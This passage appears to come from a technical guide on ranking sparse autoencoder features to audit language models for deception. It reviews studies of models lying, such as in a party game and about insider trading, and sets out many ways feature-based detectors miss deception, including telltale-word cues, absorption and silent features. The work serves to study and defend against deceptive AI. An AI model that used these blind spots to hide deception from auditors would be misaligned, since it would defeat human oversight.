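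| Ranking score | Responded at least weakly | Responded strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's *d* | 90% | 63% |
| AUC | 95% | 59% |
| Frequency ratio | 96% | 65% |

The three lists overlapped heavily, partly because candidates had to meet the same minimum standards for all of them. Still, switching to another score is unlikely to solve the problem. If reasoning passages contain "let's" and "wait" and web text doesn't, any score that compares the two will rank features for those words highly.

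The team had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples to 248 of the candidate reasoning features that did not respond to inserted words. For each feature, Gemini wrote ordinary texts meant to activate it and paraphrases of reasoning meant not to. None of the 248 passed as a reasoning feature. For example, one that fired on planning phrases also fired on directions for hikers who "first need to" find a ridge. The test is demanding, since Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and many useful features would probably fail it.

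Ma and colleagues suggest that SAEs favour such cues because of how sparsity works. In their simplified model, an activation during reasoning is:

$$h=a\,v_1+b\,g$$

Here *v*₁ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and *g* is everything else about the reasoning, spread at random over many directions. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1 and *g* covers 100 directions. The cue has a value of 1, and each of the other directions typically has a value of about 0.1. If the sparsity penalty removes everything below 0.25, the cue remains and about 99 of the other 100 values become zero. The same could happen with deception, since people and models can deceive in many ways but often reuse stock phrases. This argument depends on the behaviour having no stable direction of its own. If it has one, an SAE could keep that direction as easily as the cue.

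To apply the test to deception, an auditor can insert words such as "secret" and "lie", along with each candidate's own most activating words, into honest replies. The inserted words should have an innocent meaning, as in "the secret to good bread is time", because "keep this secret" could make the reply about concealment. The auditor can insert neutral words into other copies to measure how much any interruption changes the activation. The auditor should also rewrite deceptive replies to remove the telltale words but keep the deception. The made-up firing rates below show two possible results.

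| Replies | Feature X | Feature Y |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2% | 3% |
| Honest, with "secret" or "lie" inserted | 85% | 6% |
| Honest, with neutral words inserted | 3% | 4% |
| Deceptive | 60% | 55% |
| Deceptive, rewritten without those words | 4% | 52% |

Feature X would have ranked slightly above Y in the original comparison, but it detects the words "secret" and "lie", so the auditor can relabel it accordingly and stop investigating it. Y remains a good candidate. The auditor could run the same test on the feature in the deceptive Llama model that fires on phrases such as "As an AI language model", by inserting that phrase into the confessions and checking whether the difference disappears.

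A second contrast set about different situations is another good check. When Ma and colleagues ranked features in the Gemma 3 models on two reasoning datasets, the two top-100 lists shared only 11 to 32 features. A feature that ranks high on only one dataset may reflect that dataset's style or subject.

### Features that fire on almost everything

Auditors often remove very common features because they are hard to interpret and clutter the list. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in Gemma 2 2B. To test whether these dense features were just a by-product of SAE training, the team removed their directions from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned very few dense features. Removing the same number of ordinary features did not have this effect,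 so the dense ones must reflect something in the model itself.

Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so that one fires when a quantity is high and the other when it is low. Sun and colleagues found dense features that track a token's position in a sentence or paragraph, others that respond to nouns and verbs, and others that promote next words beginning with a particular letter. Some also affect how spread out the model's predictions are over possible next words. They could explain fewer than half of the dense features, and they did not test whether any play a part in deception or other unsafe behaviour.

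The most interesting kind of feature for an audit seems to track whatever the current text is about. One pair of these features separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The team steered the model with 11 such pairs and had a language model judge which of the two ideas each continuation resembled. The judge rated 2% to 5% of the results unclear when it was given examples from the same text, and 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. A feature like this could track a hidden ledger in one conversation and a recipe in the next, so a label based on a mixture of texts would be of little use to the auditor.

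A cutoff at 10% of tokens would discard all these features, and IDF nearly does the same. A feature that fires at random on 10% of tokens fires at least once in 99.5% of 50-token replies, so the always-positive form of IDF gives it a weight of about 0.005. The relevance weight and the frequency difference also fail, because they count the replies in which a feature fires, and this one fires in nearly every reply on both sides of the contrast set. Even if its average activation were twice as high in the deceptive replies, these counts would not show the difference.

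An auditor can instead put the dense features in a separate list and rank them by Cohen's *d*, using each feature's average activation over a reply. If two features point in opposite directions, subtracting one activation from the other gives a single value to compare. The list should be short, since Sun and colleagues' figures imply about 100 dense features at one of the model's last layers, where they are most common. At a minute each, an auditor could read them all in under two hours.

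Frequency-based rankings do need some way to filter out common features. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) wanted to make GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B produce less toxic text. They ran a string of profane and insulting terms through each model and took the ten features that fired on the most tokens. They then discarded features whose labels were unrelated to toxicity, which left three to eight per layer. The ranking used no non-toxic text for comparison, so a feature that fires on every token would have come first.

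Features chosen by frequency reduced toxicity more than features chosen by maximum activation. But the team reports no results without the manual step, so it is unclear how much the ranking contributed. For their simplest form of steering, they tried the features one at a time and reported the best result, so this test could succeed with only one good feature on the list. An auditor could reduce the manual work by running polite versions of the same sentences through the model and subtracting each feature's firing rate on them from its rate on the originals.

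### Features that stay silent when they should fire

A feature can also rank too low because it doesn't fire on some examples of its concept. One cause is feature absorption, which *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) traces to sparsity. The paper's main example is a feature for words that start with S, which fails to fire on "short".

To see why this happens, suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction *s* and "short" by a direction *h*, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. The activation on "short" is *s* + *h*. An SAE can reproduce it in two ways:

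- Two features fire, one for *s* and one for *h*, each with a value of 1. The values add up to 2.
- One feature fires, with the combined direction (*s* + *h*)/√2 and a value of √2. The total is about 1.41.

Both encodings reproduce the activation exactly, but the second uses fewer features and smaller values, so the sparsity penalty favours it. The "short" feature then includes the information about the first letter, and the general feature does not fire. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy SAE with four concepts. It recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one occurred only alongside another, the more general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present.

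In Gemma 2 2B, one feature fires on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a feature for that specific word fires instead. The "short" feature's direction matches the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as well as the first feature's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. The effect was no longer significant when the "starts with S" part was first taken out of the feature's direction.

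Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably understates the problem because it counts a case only if the general feature doesn't fire at all and one other feature clearly takes over. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, also counts cases where the general feature still fires weakly or several features share its role. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which other features take over on three of ten relevant tokens, for an absorption score of 30%.

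All these measurements are about spelling, where the correct answer is known for every word. Nobody has a similar set of correct answers for deception, so the absorption rate for deception is unknown. Yet Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption matters especially for tracking bias and deception.

Even moderate absorption could badly distort a ranking. Suppose feature A from the running example is a general feature for concealment. In a larger dictionary, five specific features, such as one for hidden accounts, each fire in its place on a different eight of its deceptive prompts.

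| Feature | Deceptive prompts | Honest prompts | w(p − q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, without absorption | 60 | 5 | 1.79 |
| A, with absorption | 20 | 5 | 0.22 |
| Each specific feature | 8 | 0 | 0.23 |

The one high-scoring feature has split into six that all rank below feature C, which scores 0.42. If the auditor treats the six as a group that fires whenever any member does, the counts return to the original 60 and 5, and the score to 1.79. The auditor can find the members by checking which features fire on deceptive prompts where feature A does not. Comparing the features' directions is less reliable, since the "short" feature only weakly resembled the general one. An auditor who tries enough combinations will find one that fits by chance, so the group needs testing on new prompts.

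### Measuring how much a feature misses

Absorption is one reason a feature fails to fire when it should, but an auditor can measure how often this happens without knowing the cause. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) showed a language model 15 texts that activate a feature and had it write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. The method doesn't use the feature's label, so a bad label can't affect the result.

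The new texts might not be similar to the examples that had activated a feature, so the team showed people some of the texts that had failed to activate it alongside those examples. The annotators rated 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate the feature.

Most features had high sensitivity, but a clear concept did not guarantee it. Among 1,347 features with high interpretability scores in a dictionary of about a million, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts containing their concept, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with about a million. A larger dictionary may contain more specific features, but auditors can rely on them slightly less on average.

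These averages may be too optimistic for an audit. Tian and colleagues tested only features with at least 15 activating examples in two million tokens, and dropped those that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. Together, the two filters excluded 79% of features in the million-feature dictionaries. The results therefore leave out most rare features and most features that need a long context, and many features for deception could be of either kind.

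An auditor can run the same test on the top features in a ranking, using longer texts. The test is most important before the auditor takes a feature's inactivity as reassuring. If a concealment feature fires on only half of the texts that resemble its examples, its absence from a transcript is weak evidence that the model concealed nothing.

### Safety as a rare subject

Safety topics make up a small part of ordinary text, so an SAE may devote few features to them. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) looked for the SAE settings that produce the most features for pornography, politics, violence and terror in a small Qwen model. They used 10,000 pairs of queries. In each pair, a language model had removed the sensitive concept from one query while changing as little else as possible.

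For each feature, they calculated the share of pairs in which it fired on the original query but not on the altered one. They then filtered features by precision and by recall, the share of original queries on which a feature fires. A language model labeled the features that passed. The table compares SAEs with 20,480 features each, trained on the same part of layer 17. Label accuracy is the correlation between a feature's actual activations and those a model predicts from its label.

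| Features that can fire per token | Features above 0.25 on the pair score | Safety features found | Average label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 130 | 366 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 406 | 1,160 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 215 | 775 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 264 | 0.38 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 0 | – |

The SAE with 2,000 active features reproduced the model's activations most accurately but yielded no safety features, so an auditor should not choose an SAE by reconstruction error alone. The setting with the most safety features also had the least accurate labels, which matters if the auditor plans to search by label.

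Weng and colleagues suggest that less sparse SAEs devote more of their features to common concepts, leaving fewer for safety. Their counting method may also explain part of the drop. When 2,000 of 20,480 features fire on each token, a typical feature fires on about 10% of tokens, and so at least once in nearly every query of moderate length. It would then fire on both queries in most pairs, so the comparison would miss it even if it fired much more strongly on one.

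Another weakness of the pair score is that it doesn't count pairs in which the feature fires only on the altered query. A feature that fired at random on half of all queries would fire on the original alone in a quarter of pairs, which gives it a score equal to the 0.25 threshold. Subtracting the share of altered-only pairs would bring its score to zero and make the pair score equal to the ordinary frequency difference.

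Requiring minimum precision and recall is a sensible way to shorten a list, but it can remove rare features. In the running example, a precision threshold removes feature C, which has a precision of only 55%, and a recall threshold removes B, which has a recall of only 4%. D has perfect precision but a recall of 15%, so an auditor who sets the recall threshold any higher would remove it, even though it could be the only feature for one kind of deception.

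The project labelled 1,758 safety features across five layers. They meet the topical grade of relevance because the team chose them by how they respond to text about dangerous subjects. The SAEs' training data also focused on those subjects, so public SAEs trained on general text may have fewer such features. Weng and colleagues list deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, as a topic for future work.

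When a rare feature looks promising, the best remedy is to collect more examples of whatever it responds to. If the four prompts that activate feature B all involve hidden bank accounts, the auditor can write 50 more deceptive prompts about hidden accounts and 50 honest ones about ordinary accounts. If B fires on ten of the new prompts, all deceptive, the chance that an irrelevant feature would do the same is about 0.06%. Because the auditor chose B before writing the new prompts, this *p*-value needs no correction for the rest of the dictionary. An auditor who follows up 20 rare features this way should correct for 20 tests, which sets a much less strict threshold than correcting for 131,072.

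### Checks for common heuristics

| Heuristic | How it can fail | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by precision | Rare features reach 100% by luck | Shuffle the labels, then test the top features on new prompts |
| Rank by any difference between deceptive and honest replies | Features for telltale words rank high | Insert the words into honest replies and remove them from deceptive ones |
| Rank by frequency on harmful text alone | Features for grammar and format rank high | Subtract the firing rate on matched harmless text |
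| Remove common features or weight by IDF | Dense features that change with the behaviour disappear | Rank dense features separately by average activation |
| Keep only features with high average activation or recall | Features for one specific kind of deception disappear | Write more prompts of the kind that activate them |
| Score each feature separately | Absorption spreads one concept over several low-ranked features | See what fires on deceptive prompts that the general feature misses, and score the group on new prompts |
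| Treat a feature's silence as a sign of honesty | The feature misses texts that resemble its own examples | Generate similar texts and measure its sensitivity |

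## Searching feature labels and combining rankings

An auditor can also search a dictionary by its labels, for example by typing "hiding information from the user" into a search box. This takes seconds, needs no contrast set, and can find a feature that fires too rarely to score well on counts. But the search compares the query only with the labels, so its results can only be as good as the labels are.

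An auditor with a contrast set can rank features both by label and by activation. Search engines often produce more than one ranking too, and many merge them with a simple formula called reciprocal rank fusion.

### From a query to a list of features

A full label search has five steps:

1. Write a label for every feature, based on texts that activate it.
2. Run each label through an embedding model, which turns text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
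3. Expand the query by having a language model suggest related phrases.
4. Embed the phrases and find the labels with the closest vectors.
5. Have a language model read the closest labels, discard the irrelevant ones and put the rest in order.

The first step, writing the labels, has the most ways to go wrong. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI tested several ways of writing labels, treating each label as a prediction of which texts will activate the feature. For a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word stop" is too broad and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Labels written only from the texts that activate a feature most strongly tended to be too narrow, and labels written from examples across the whole range of activations were better. Labelling 1.5 million features with an open model is estimated to cost only $1,300.

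Some features can't be labelled from activating texts. EleutherAI describes one in a small model called Pythia that fires on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation with no visible pattern, but makes the words "her", "she" and "herself" more likely. It is one of a group of features that the model uses for a task in research on gender bias. An auditor searching for "gender" would find it only if the labelling model's input had also included the words that the feature promotes.

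Jiang and colleagues used query expansion to group texts by a chosen property. They had a language model turn a request into up to ten phrases, then kept the 100 labels closest to each phrase. For deception, the phrases might include "cover story", "withholding information" and "false reassurance". Expansion might have found Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for internal conflicts, but only if the language model had included conflict among its phrases for deception. Ten phrases can return up to 1,000 labels, so the re-ranking step is useful.

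Jiang and colleagues' re-ranking prompt defines a feature as relevant if it is likely to appear in a text that fits the query. An auditor should replace this definition with the grade of relevance the audit needs, such as "likely to fire while the model conceals something". The language model that does the re-ranking is given only the feature labels, so it can't correct for a wrong label. Adding a few activating texts for each candidate feature would make that possible.

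### Ranking texts through labelled features

Jiang and colleagues tested label search on six collections of 10,000 texts each, including chatbot replies, reasoning traces and short stories. The queries described properties, such as "the model expresses empathy". For each query, they found relevant features by label, then ranked the texts, rather than the features, by a weighted sum of those features' activations.

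The method's temperature setting controlled how evenly it spread weight over the features. Results were poor on every collection at the lowest temperature, which puts nearly all the weight on the top feature. The team attributes this to individual labels being narrow and imprecise, so the method has to combine several. An auditor who opens features one at a time does not benefit from combining labels.

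The table shows some of the queries on which label search did much better or much worse than an ordinary embedding search of the texts with an expanded query. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as relevant texts move up the list.

| Query | Label of the top feature | Label search | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply is repetitive or stuck in a loop | Model is stuck in a repetitive output loop | 0.532 | 0.129 |
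| Reply mixes languages | Language switching points in multilingual conversations | 0.733 | 0.370 |
| Reply is brief | Instructions requesting brief or concise responses | 0.434 | 0.657 |
| Text is angry or hostile | Aggressive or hostile actions being actively carried out | 0.176 | 0.462 |
| Text is sexually explicit | Sexually explicit erotic narrative passages | 0.063 | 0.436 |

For the query about loops, embedding search returned texts that discuss repetition, while label search returned texts that repeat themselves. Label search can therefore find examples of a behaviour and not just discussion of it. The query about brevity went wrong because the top feature responds to requests for short answers rather than to short answers themselves. The last row is more worrying for an auditor because the search nearly failed even though the label fits the query almost perfectly, and no one could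 have spotted the problem from the list of labels.

Re-ranking the labels improved results only slightly. Writing new labels from texts similar to those being searched also helped, so an auditor searching chat transcripts should use labels written from chat transcripts.

### Deception features that stayed silent

A label search can return features that sound relevant but are often inactive when a model lies, as DeLeeuw and colleagues found when they tested the party game. They searched a Gemma dictionary of about 16,000 features for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "falsehood". Besides the secrecy feature that fired reliably, the search found features labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts". These were inactive in most of the game's lies, and also in examples of a model lying to its managers about insider trading.

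DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that automatic labels fail to capture strategic dishonesty. But the labels may be accurate, since a feature for misinformation in the news would not be expected to activate when a player falsely claims to be a Liberal. In that case, the mistake was using a feature that represents a topic to detect a behaviour. Reading the texts that activate each feature would help show whether its label is accurate, but the paper reports no such check.

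Attempts to steer Llama 3.3 70B mostly failed, with a few exceptions. Raising a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" to its maximum made the model admit guilt, as in a public apology. Nobody searching for deception would open a feature with that label. Only one feature, for people falling for trickery, could make the model lie when it otherwise would not have. These are isolated observations from a small experiment, but they suggest that an auditor shouldn't restrict causal tests to features with promising labels.

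### Bad labels and bad features

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool for finding out why a label is poor. Three language models each label every feature, and an expert compares the labels with 20 activating texts. The expert then puts the feature into one of five categories:

- **Well explained:** the labels match the texts.
- **Missed syntax:** the labels leave out a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix.
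- **Missed context:** the labels leave out a shared topic or tone.
- **Noisy activation:** the texts have nothing clear in common.
- **Incoherent splitting:** two features divide one concept arbitrarily. For example, one fires on words that begin with "sta" and the other takes over for "state".

Three experts used the tool on 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B. They judged 45% to 51% of the features to be well explained and 43% to 46% to be noisy. Missed syntax and missed context, the only problems that better labelling can fix, together made up 5% to 9%.

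These shares are rough because each expert gave a final category to only about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest. The classifier was much less accurate than the experts on a test set of 233 features. The experts also saw both weak and strong activations, so a feature that is clear only when it fires strongly might have looked noisy. But noisy features outnumbered poorly labelled ones even among the features judged by hand, so rewriting labels would probably solve only a small part of the problem.

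Automatic quality scores are a poor substitute for reading the texts that activate a feature. When Kim and colleagues sorted features by these scores alone, they classed 58% of the noisy ones as well explained. An auditor should read the activating texts of any feature that matters to a conclusion, even if its label has a high score.

### Labels that hold in English but not in Serbian

A label can also be accurate for the texts it came from but misleading elsewhere. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one to the other exactly, so the test could change the script without changing the words.

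The model, Gemma 3 27B, represented some meaning across languages. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase shared 39% of the features that fired on either one, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. Karne then selected features that fired on both sentences in a paraphrase pair and had labels describing content, such as "political leaders". The table shows how often these features failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

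| Version | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, original wording | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

Karne notes that choosing features that fire in English and Russian makes the gap between those languages and Serbian look larger. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts, which still differ by nine percentage points at layer 53. The test also used only the last token of each sentence. A feature for political leaders that fired on the leader's name but not on the last token would count as a miss, so an auditor who takes the maximum over all tokens might see fewer misses.

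In a check of some of the features, the labels mostly fit the features' strongest examples, and labels from a second language model gave nearly the same results. New labels would therefore not have fixed the problem, because the features themselves respond less reliably to Serbian. An auditor who plans to use a feature on transcripts in several languages should translate part of the contrast set and measure how often the feature fires in each language.

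### When the dictionary has no such feature

A search of feature labels can fail because no label describes the pattern. Jiang and colleagues hid a few Croatian texts full of emojis in a larger collection, and a Gemma dictionary with about 16,000 features failed to reveal the pattern. None of its labels contained the word "Croatian" or "Slavic". Dictionaries with about 65,000 features recovered some of the planted patterns, but with a lot of noise.

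A label search also can't return the roughly 4,000 features in the Goodfire dictionary that have no published label, though ranking by activation can.

An embedding search always returns the labels closest to the query, even when they match poorly, so a full page of results is no evidence that the right feature exists. The next table lists ways to distinguish the main causes of failure.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Next step |
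|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong | The activating texts don't fit the label | Write a new label from texts like those in the audit |
| The label is right, but for a topic | The texts fit the label, but the feature is silent while the model deceives | Rank features by activation on a contrast set |
| The dictionary has no suitable feature | No feature separates new deceptive replies from honest ones, but a probe on the full activations does | Try a larger dictionary or another layer |

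### Reciprocal rank fusion

Label similarity and activation scores have different units, so adding them directly makes no sense. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only each item's position in the lists. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, give the formula, which for a feature *f* is:

$$\text{RRF}(f)=\sum_{\text{lists}}\frac{1}{60+\text{rank}(f)}$$

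Suppose feature E ranks 3rd by label and 400th by activation, while feature F ranks 40th by both.

| Feature | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1/63 + 1/460 | 0.0180 |
| F | 1/100 + 1/100 | 0.0200 |

F wins because both lists support it. E would need to rank 182nd or better by activation to overtake it.

The constant 60 limits how much a single high position can count. Without it, E would score 0.336 and F only 0.05. F ranks above E once the constant exceeds about 42. Cormack and colleagues chose 60 in a pilot test on text search and found that the exact value made little difference to average results, but it can still change which of two features an auditor reads first.

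With 200 inspections, the order of E and F may not matter. If both lists rank the whole dictionary, a feature ranked 3rd in one list can't fall below 130th in the merged list, however low it ranks in the other. Every feature in the top 20 of either list will be in the top 200 of the merged list.

Features ranked lower have no such guarantee. For example, a feature might rank 60th by activation but 50,000th by label because its label never mentions deception. Its merged score would be lower than that of a feature ranked 179th in both lists, so it might miss the top 200. An auditor who distrusts the labels could instead read the top 100 of each list, which would include this feature.

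### When merging lists helps

In tests on text search, Cormack and colleagues found that the merged ranking beat the best single one by about 4% on average. The exception was a set of searches in which one ranking came from a system that used human input. That ranking scored 0.352, but merging it with the automatic ones gave only 0.283. Merging can therefore make results worse when one ranking is much better than the others.

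Chauhan and Agarwal (2026), in *The Fusion Tax*, measured this loss query by query on seven text collections, merging BM25 with an embedding search. Even their best method, a weighted average of the two scores, did worse than the better of the two searches on 13% to 48% of queries. It still beat embedding search on average in every collection, while reciprocal rank fusion did so only where the two searches were about equally good. They also found it hard to predict which queries merging would hurt, so an auditor probably can't tell in advance which audit questions will get worse rankings.

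Jiang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They merged their label search with the embedding search, again to rank texts. The table is sorted by the gap between the two searches' scores, which are average precision over all queries.

| Collection | Embedding search | Label search | Merged | Change from the better search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web and other documents | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 | +0.084 |
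| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 | +0.056 |
| Chatbot replies | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 | +0.058 |
| Chatbot prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 | +0.058 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 | +0.028 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 | −0.013 |

Merging helped most where the two searches performed about equally well, and slightly worsened the results where their performance differed most. The gains also depended on differences in what the searches found. Label search ranked the relevant texts quite differently from the other methods, so each search could make up for some of the other's misses.

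An auditor can apply the same test to features by reading the top 30 from each list and comparing how many are relevant. If the numbers are similar, merging the lists is reasonable. If the activation list has twelve relevant features and the label list has two, the auditor should mostly follow the activation list. A weighted average of scores could reflect that difference, but the auditor must first convert both scores to a common scale, and one extreme value can distort the conversion.

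### Errors that both lists share

Agreement between two lists is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. *A Formal Account of Effectiveness Evaluation and Ranking Fusion* (2018) traces this idea to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If many judges are each right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority is almost always right. Suppose three methods each wrongly accept 30% of irrelevant features. A majority vote accepts about 22% of those features if the errors are independent, but still accepts 30% if all three methods make the same errors.

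Label and activation rankings can easily share errors, because both depend on the texts that make a feature fire. Consider feature X, which detects the words "secret" and "lie". Its label would probably mention secrecy, so it might rank 2nd by label and 10th by activation, for a merged score of 0.0304. A real concealment feature labelled "customer service replies" might rank 5,000th by label and 12th by activation, for a score of 0.0141. Although the two features are only two places apart by activation, the merged list would place the concealment feature behind every feature that ranks 81st or better in both lists. The auditor should therefore run the word-insertion test on the top of each list before merging.

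Adding more lists of the same kind makes this worse. The selection value and the Jensen–Shannon divergence come from the same four counts, so including both mostly counts the activation evidence twice and the labels once. Labels from a second language model add little if both models are given the same examples. A third list is more useful if it ranks features by something else, such as how much each one affects the model's output.

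## Re-ranking candidates by their causal effect

Rankings by activation or by label show which features are associated with a behaviour. To find out which ones help produce it, an auditor has to change a feature and see what the model does. Testing every feature this way would take far too long, so auditors usually narrow the dictionary to a few hundred candidates with a score that is quick to compute, then re-rank those with slower causal tests.

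The second stage can only reorder the features that the first stage passes on. If the first stage's score ranks a feature 5,000th, nobody will test it. Attribution is a causal score that takes little enough compute to run on the whole dictionary, so it can also help choose the candidates.

### Ablation, steering and attribution

Ablation removes a feature's contribution to the activation. Zero-ablation sets the feature's value to zero, and mean-ablation sets it to its average over ordinary prompts. The auditor then runs the rest of the model and records how some output changes, such as the log probability of a deceptive reply. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation, whether or not the feature fired. The model usually writes new replies under steering, and a judge grades them.

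Ablation tests whether a feature contributed to a particular reply, while steering tests whether it could change one, so the two can give different results. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which uses a toy model with known features, points out that an SAE direction can match a true feature even though the encoder never fires when that feature is present. Steering along such a direction might change the reply, but ablating the SAE feature would have no effect.

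Attribution estimates the result of either intervention without carrying it out. It uses the gradient *g*, which measures how fast the output changes as each entry of the activation changes. For a feature with direction *d*, the estimate for one prompt is:

$$\text{attribution}=\sum_{t}\Delta_t\,(g_t\cdot d)$$

Δ is the change the intervention would make to the feature's value on token *t*. For zero-ablation, it is the negative of the current value, and for steering, it is the amount chosen to add. In this made-up example, the output is the log probability of a lie, and each feature acts on one token.

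| Feature | Current value | g · d | Attribution, zero-ablation | Attribution, steering by +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 2.0 | 0.4 | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| Accounting | 8.0 | 0.01 | −0.08 | +0.01 |
| Cover stories | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | +0.9 |

The accounting feature activates most strongly but has little effect on the probability of the lie. Removing the secrecy feature should lower the lie's log probability by 0.8, which would reduce a 30% chance to about 13%. The cover-stories feature was inactive, so it did not contribute to this reply, but it is the best of the three for steering.

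One forward and one backward pass per prompt give the gradient, and multiplying the gradient by each feature's direction scores every feature in the dictionary. Ablation needs a new forward pass for each feature, and steering needs new replies at several strengths. The next table lists the compute each method needs for 100 prompts and eight steering strengths.

| Test | 131,072 features | 200 candidates |
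|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 100 forward and backward passes | The same |
| Ablation | 13.1 million forward passes | 20,000 forward passes |
| Steering | 105 million replies | 160,000 replies |

The auditor can skip ablating features that are inactive on a prompt, which greatly reduces the figure in the second row. Steering every feature in the dictionary is still infeasible.

Attribution is a linear estimate, so it is accurate only if the gradient stays about the same as the feature's activation changes. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) gives the flat part of an S-shaped curve as a case where it fails. The gradient there is close to zero, but a large enough change in the activation would still change the output a lot.

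### What activation statistics leave open

Suppose two features have the same value on every natural prompt. One model's output depends only on the first feature, and another model's output depends only on the second. Both models produce identical activations and outputs on these prompts, so any statistic computed from that data is the same for both. But ablating the first feature changes only the first model's output.

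*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this. Natural prompts vary a model's activations in some directions but not in others. Adding a term to the model's output that grows along one of the unvaried directions leaves the output unchanged on every natural prompt, so every correlation, firing-rate difference and probe stays the same. But the term changes the effect of an intervention that moves the activations along that direction, and it can be chosen to give that effect any size and either sign.

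The proof requires an intervention that goes outside the range of natural variation, and nearly all the interventions in the team's experiments did. The team analysed prompts in groups of at most eleven, which can differ in at most ten directions, while an activation has hundreds or thousands of entries per token. More than 99.9% of a typical steering edit's length lay outside those directions. A larger contrast set would cover more directions, so this figure would not apply to it.

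Activation scores may still be useful for guessing effects, but the theorem shows that they can't determine those effects without further assumptions. An auditor with access to the model's weights doesn't need such assumptions, because the gradient supplies the missing information.

Guo and colleagues then ask why an estimate based on activations goes wrong. They fit a simple probe, a straight line that relates the output to the activation's component along the feature's direction, measured on the prompt's last token. Multiplying the line's slope by the size of the edit gives a predicted change. The gap between this prediction and the attribution splits exactly into three parts:

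- **The Stein residual:** a line drawn across different prompts can have a different slope from the model's response around each prompt.
- **The omitted-variable term:** the probe credits the feature with the effect of something else that varies with it, or misses an edit on tokens the probe does not read.
- **The edit–gradient covariance:** an ablation may remove most on the prompts where the model is most sensitive. This part is zero for steering, which applies the same push everywhere.

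The paper gives a small example of each. The last column below adds the average change in the output from making the full edit.

| Part | Output and data | Edit | Probe | Attribution | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | x³, where x is −1 or 1 | Add 1 to x | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | y, where x always equals y | Add 1 to x | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Covariance | x²/4, where x is 0 or 2 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

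In the third example, the probe gives the exact effect of the full ablation, but attribution overestimates it by a factor of two. Computing a gradient therefore can't replace running the ablation on the features that matter.

### How well gradients predicted real interventions

Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with an SAE at one layer. Their eleven tasks were:

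- **Factual recall:** country capitals in two formats, country languages, birthplaces and occupations.
- **Words:** antonyms and last letters.
- **Patterns in the prompt:** continuing a pattern from examples, and working out which of two named people a sentence refers to.
- **Arithmetic:** addition and two-digit subtraction.

None of these is a safety task. In each, the output was the log probability of a known answer, but a deceptive reply can take many forms.

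They chose candidate features with FDFI, a statistical test of feature importance that allows for correlations between features. Then they ablated the candidates one at a time on held-out prompts. When an ablation had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe.

A coin toss would get half of them right, but Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a miss, and the probe predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive on the last token. On three of the four models, this happened for 39% to 53% of the feature–task pairs. Where the probe and the attribution both gave non-negligible values, their signs agreed for about two-thirds of pairs (217 of 331). So the probe carries some information about direction, though much less than the gradient. Probes that averaged over all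 the prompt's tokens rarely predicted zero, but on average across tasks they still disagreed with the attribution's sign in 16% to 54% of cases.

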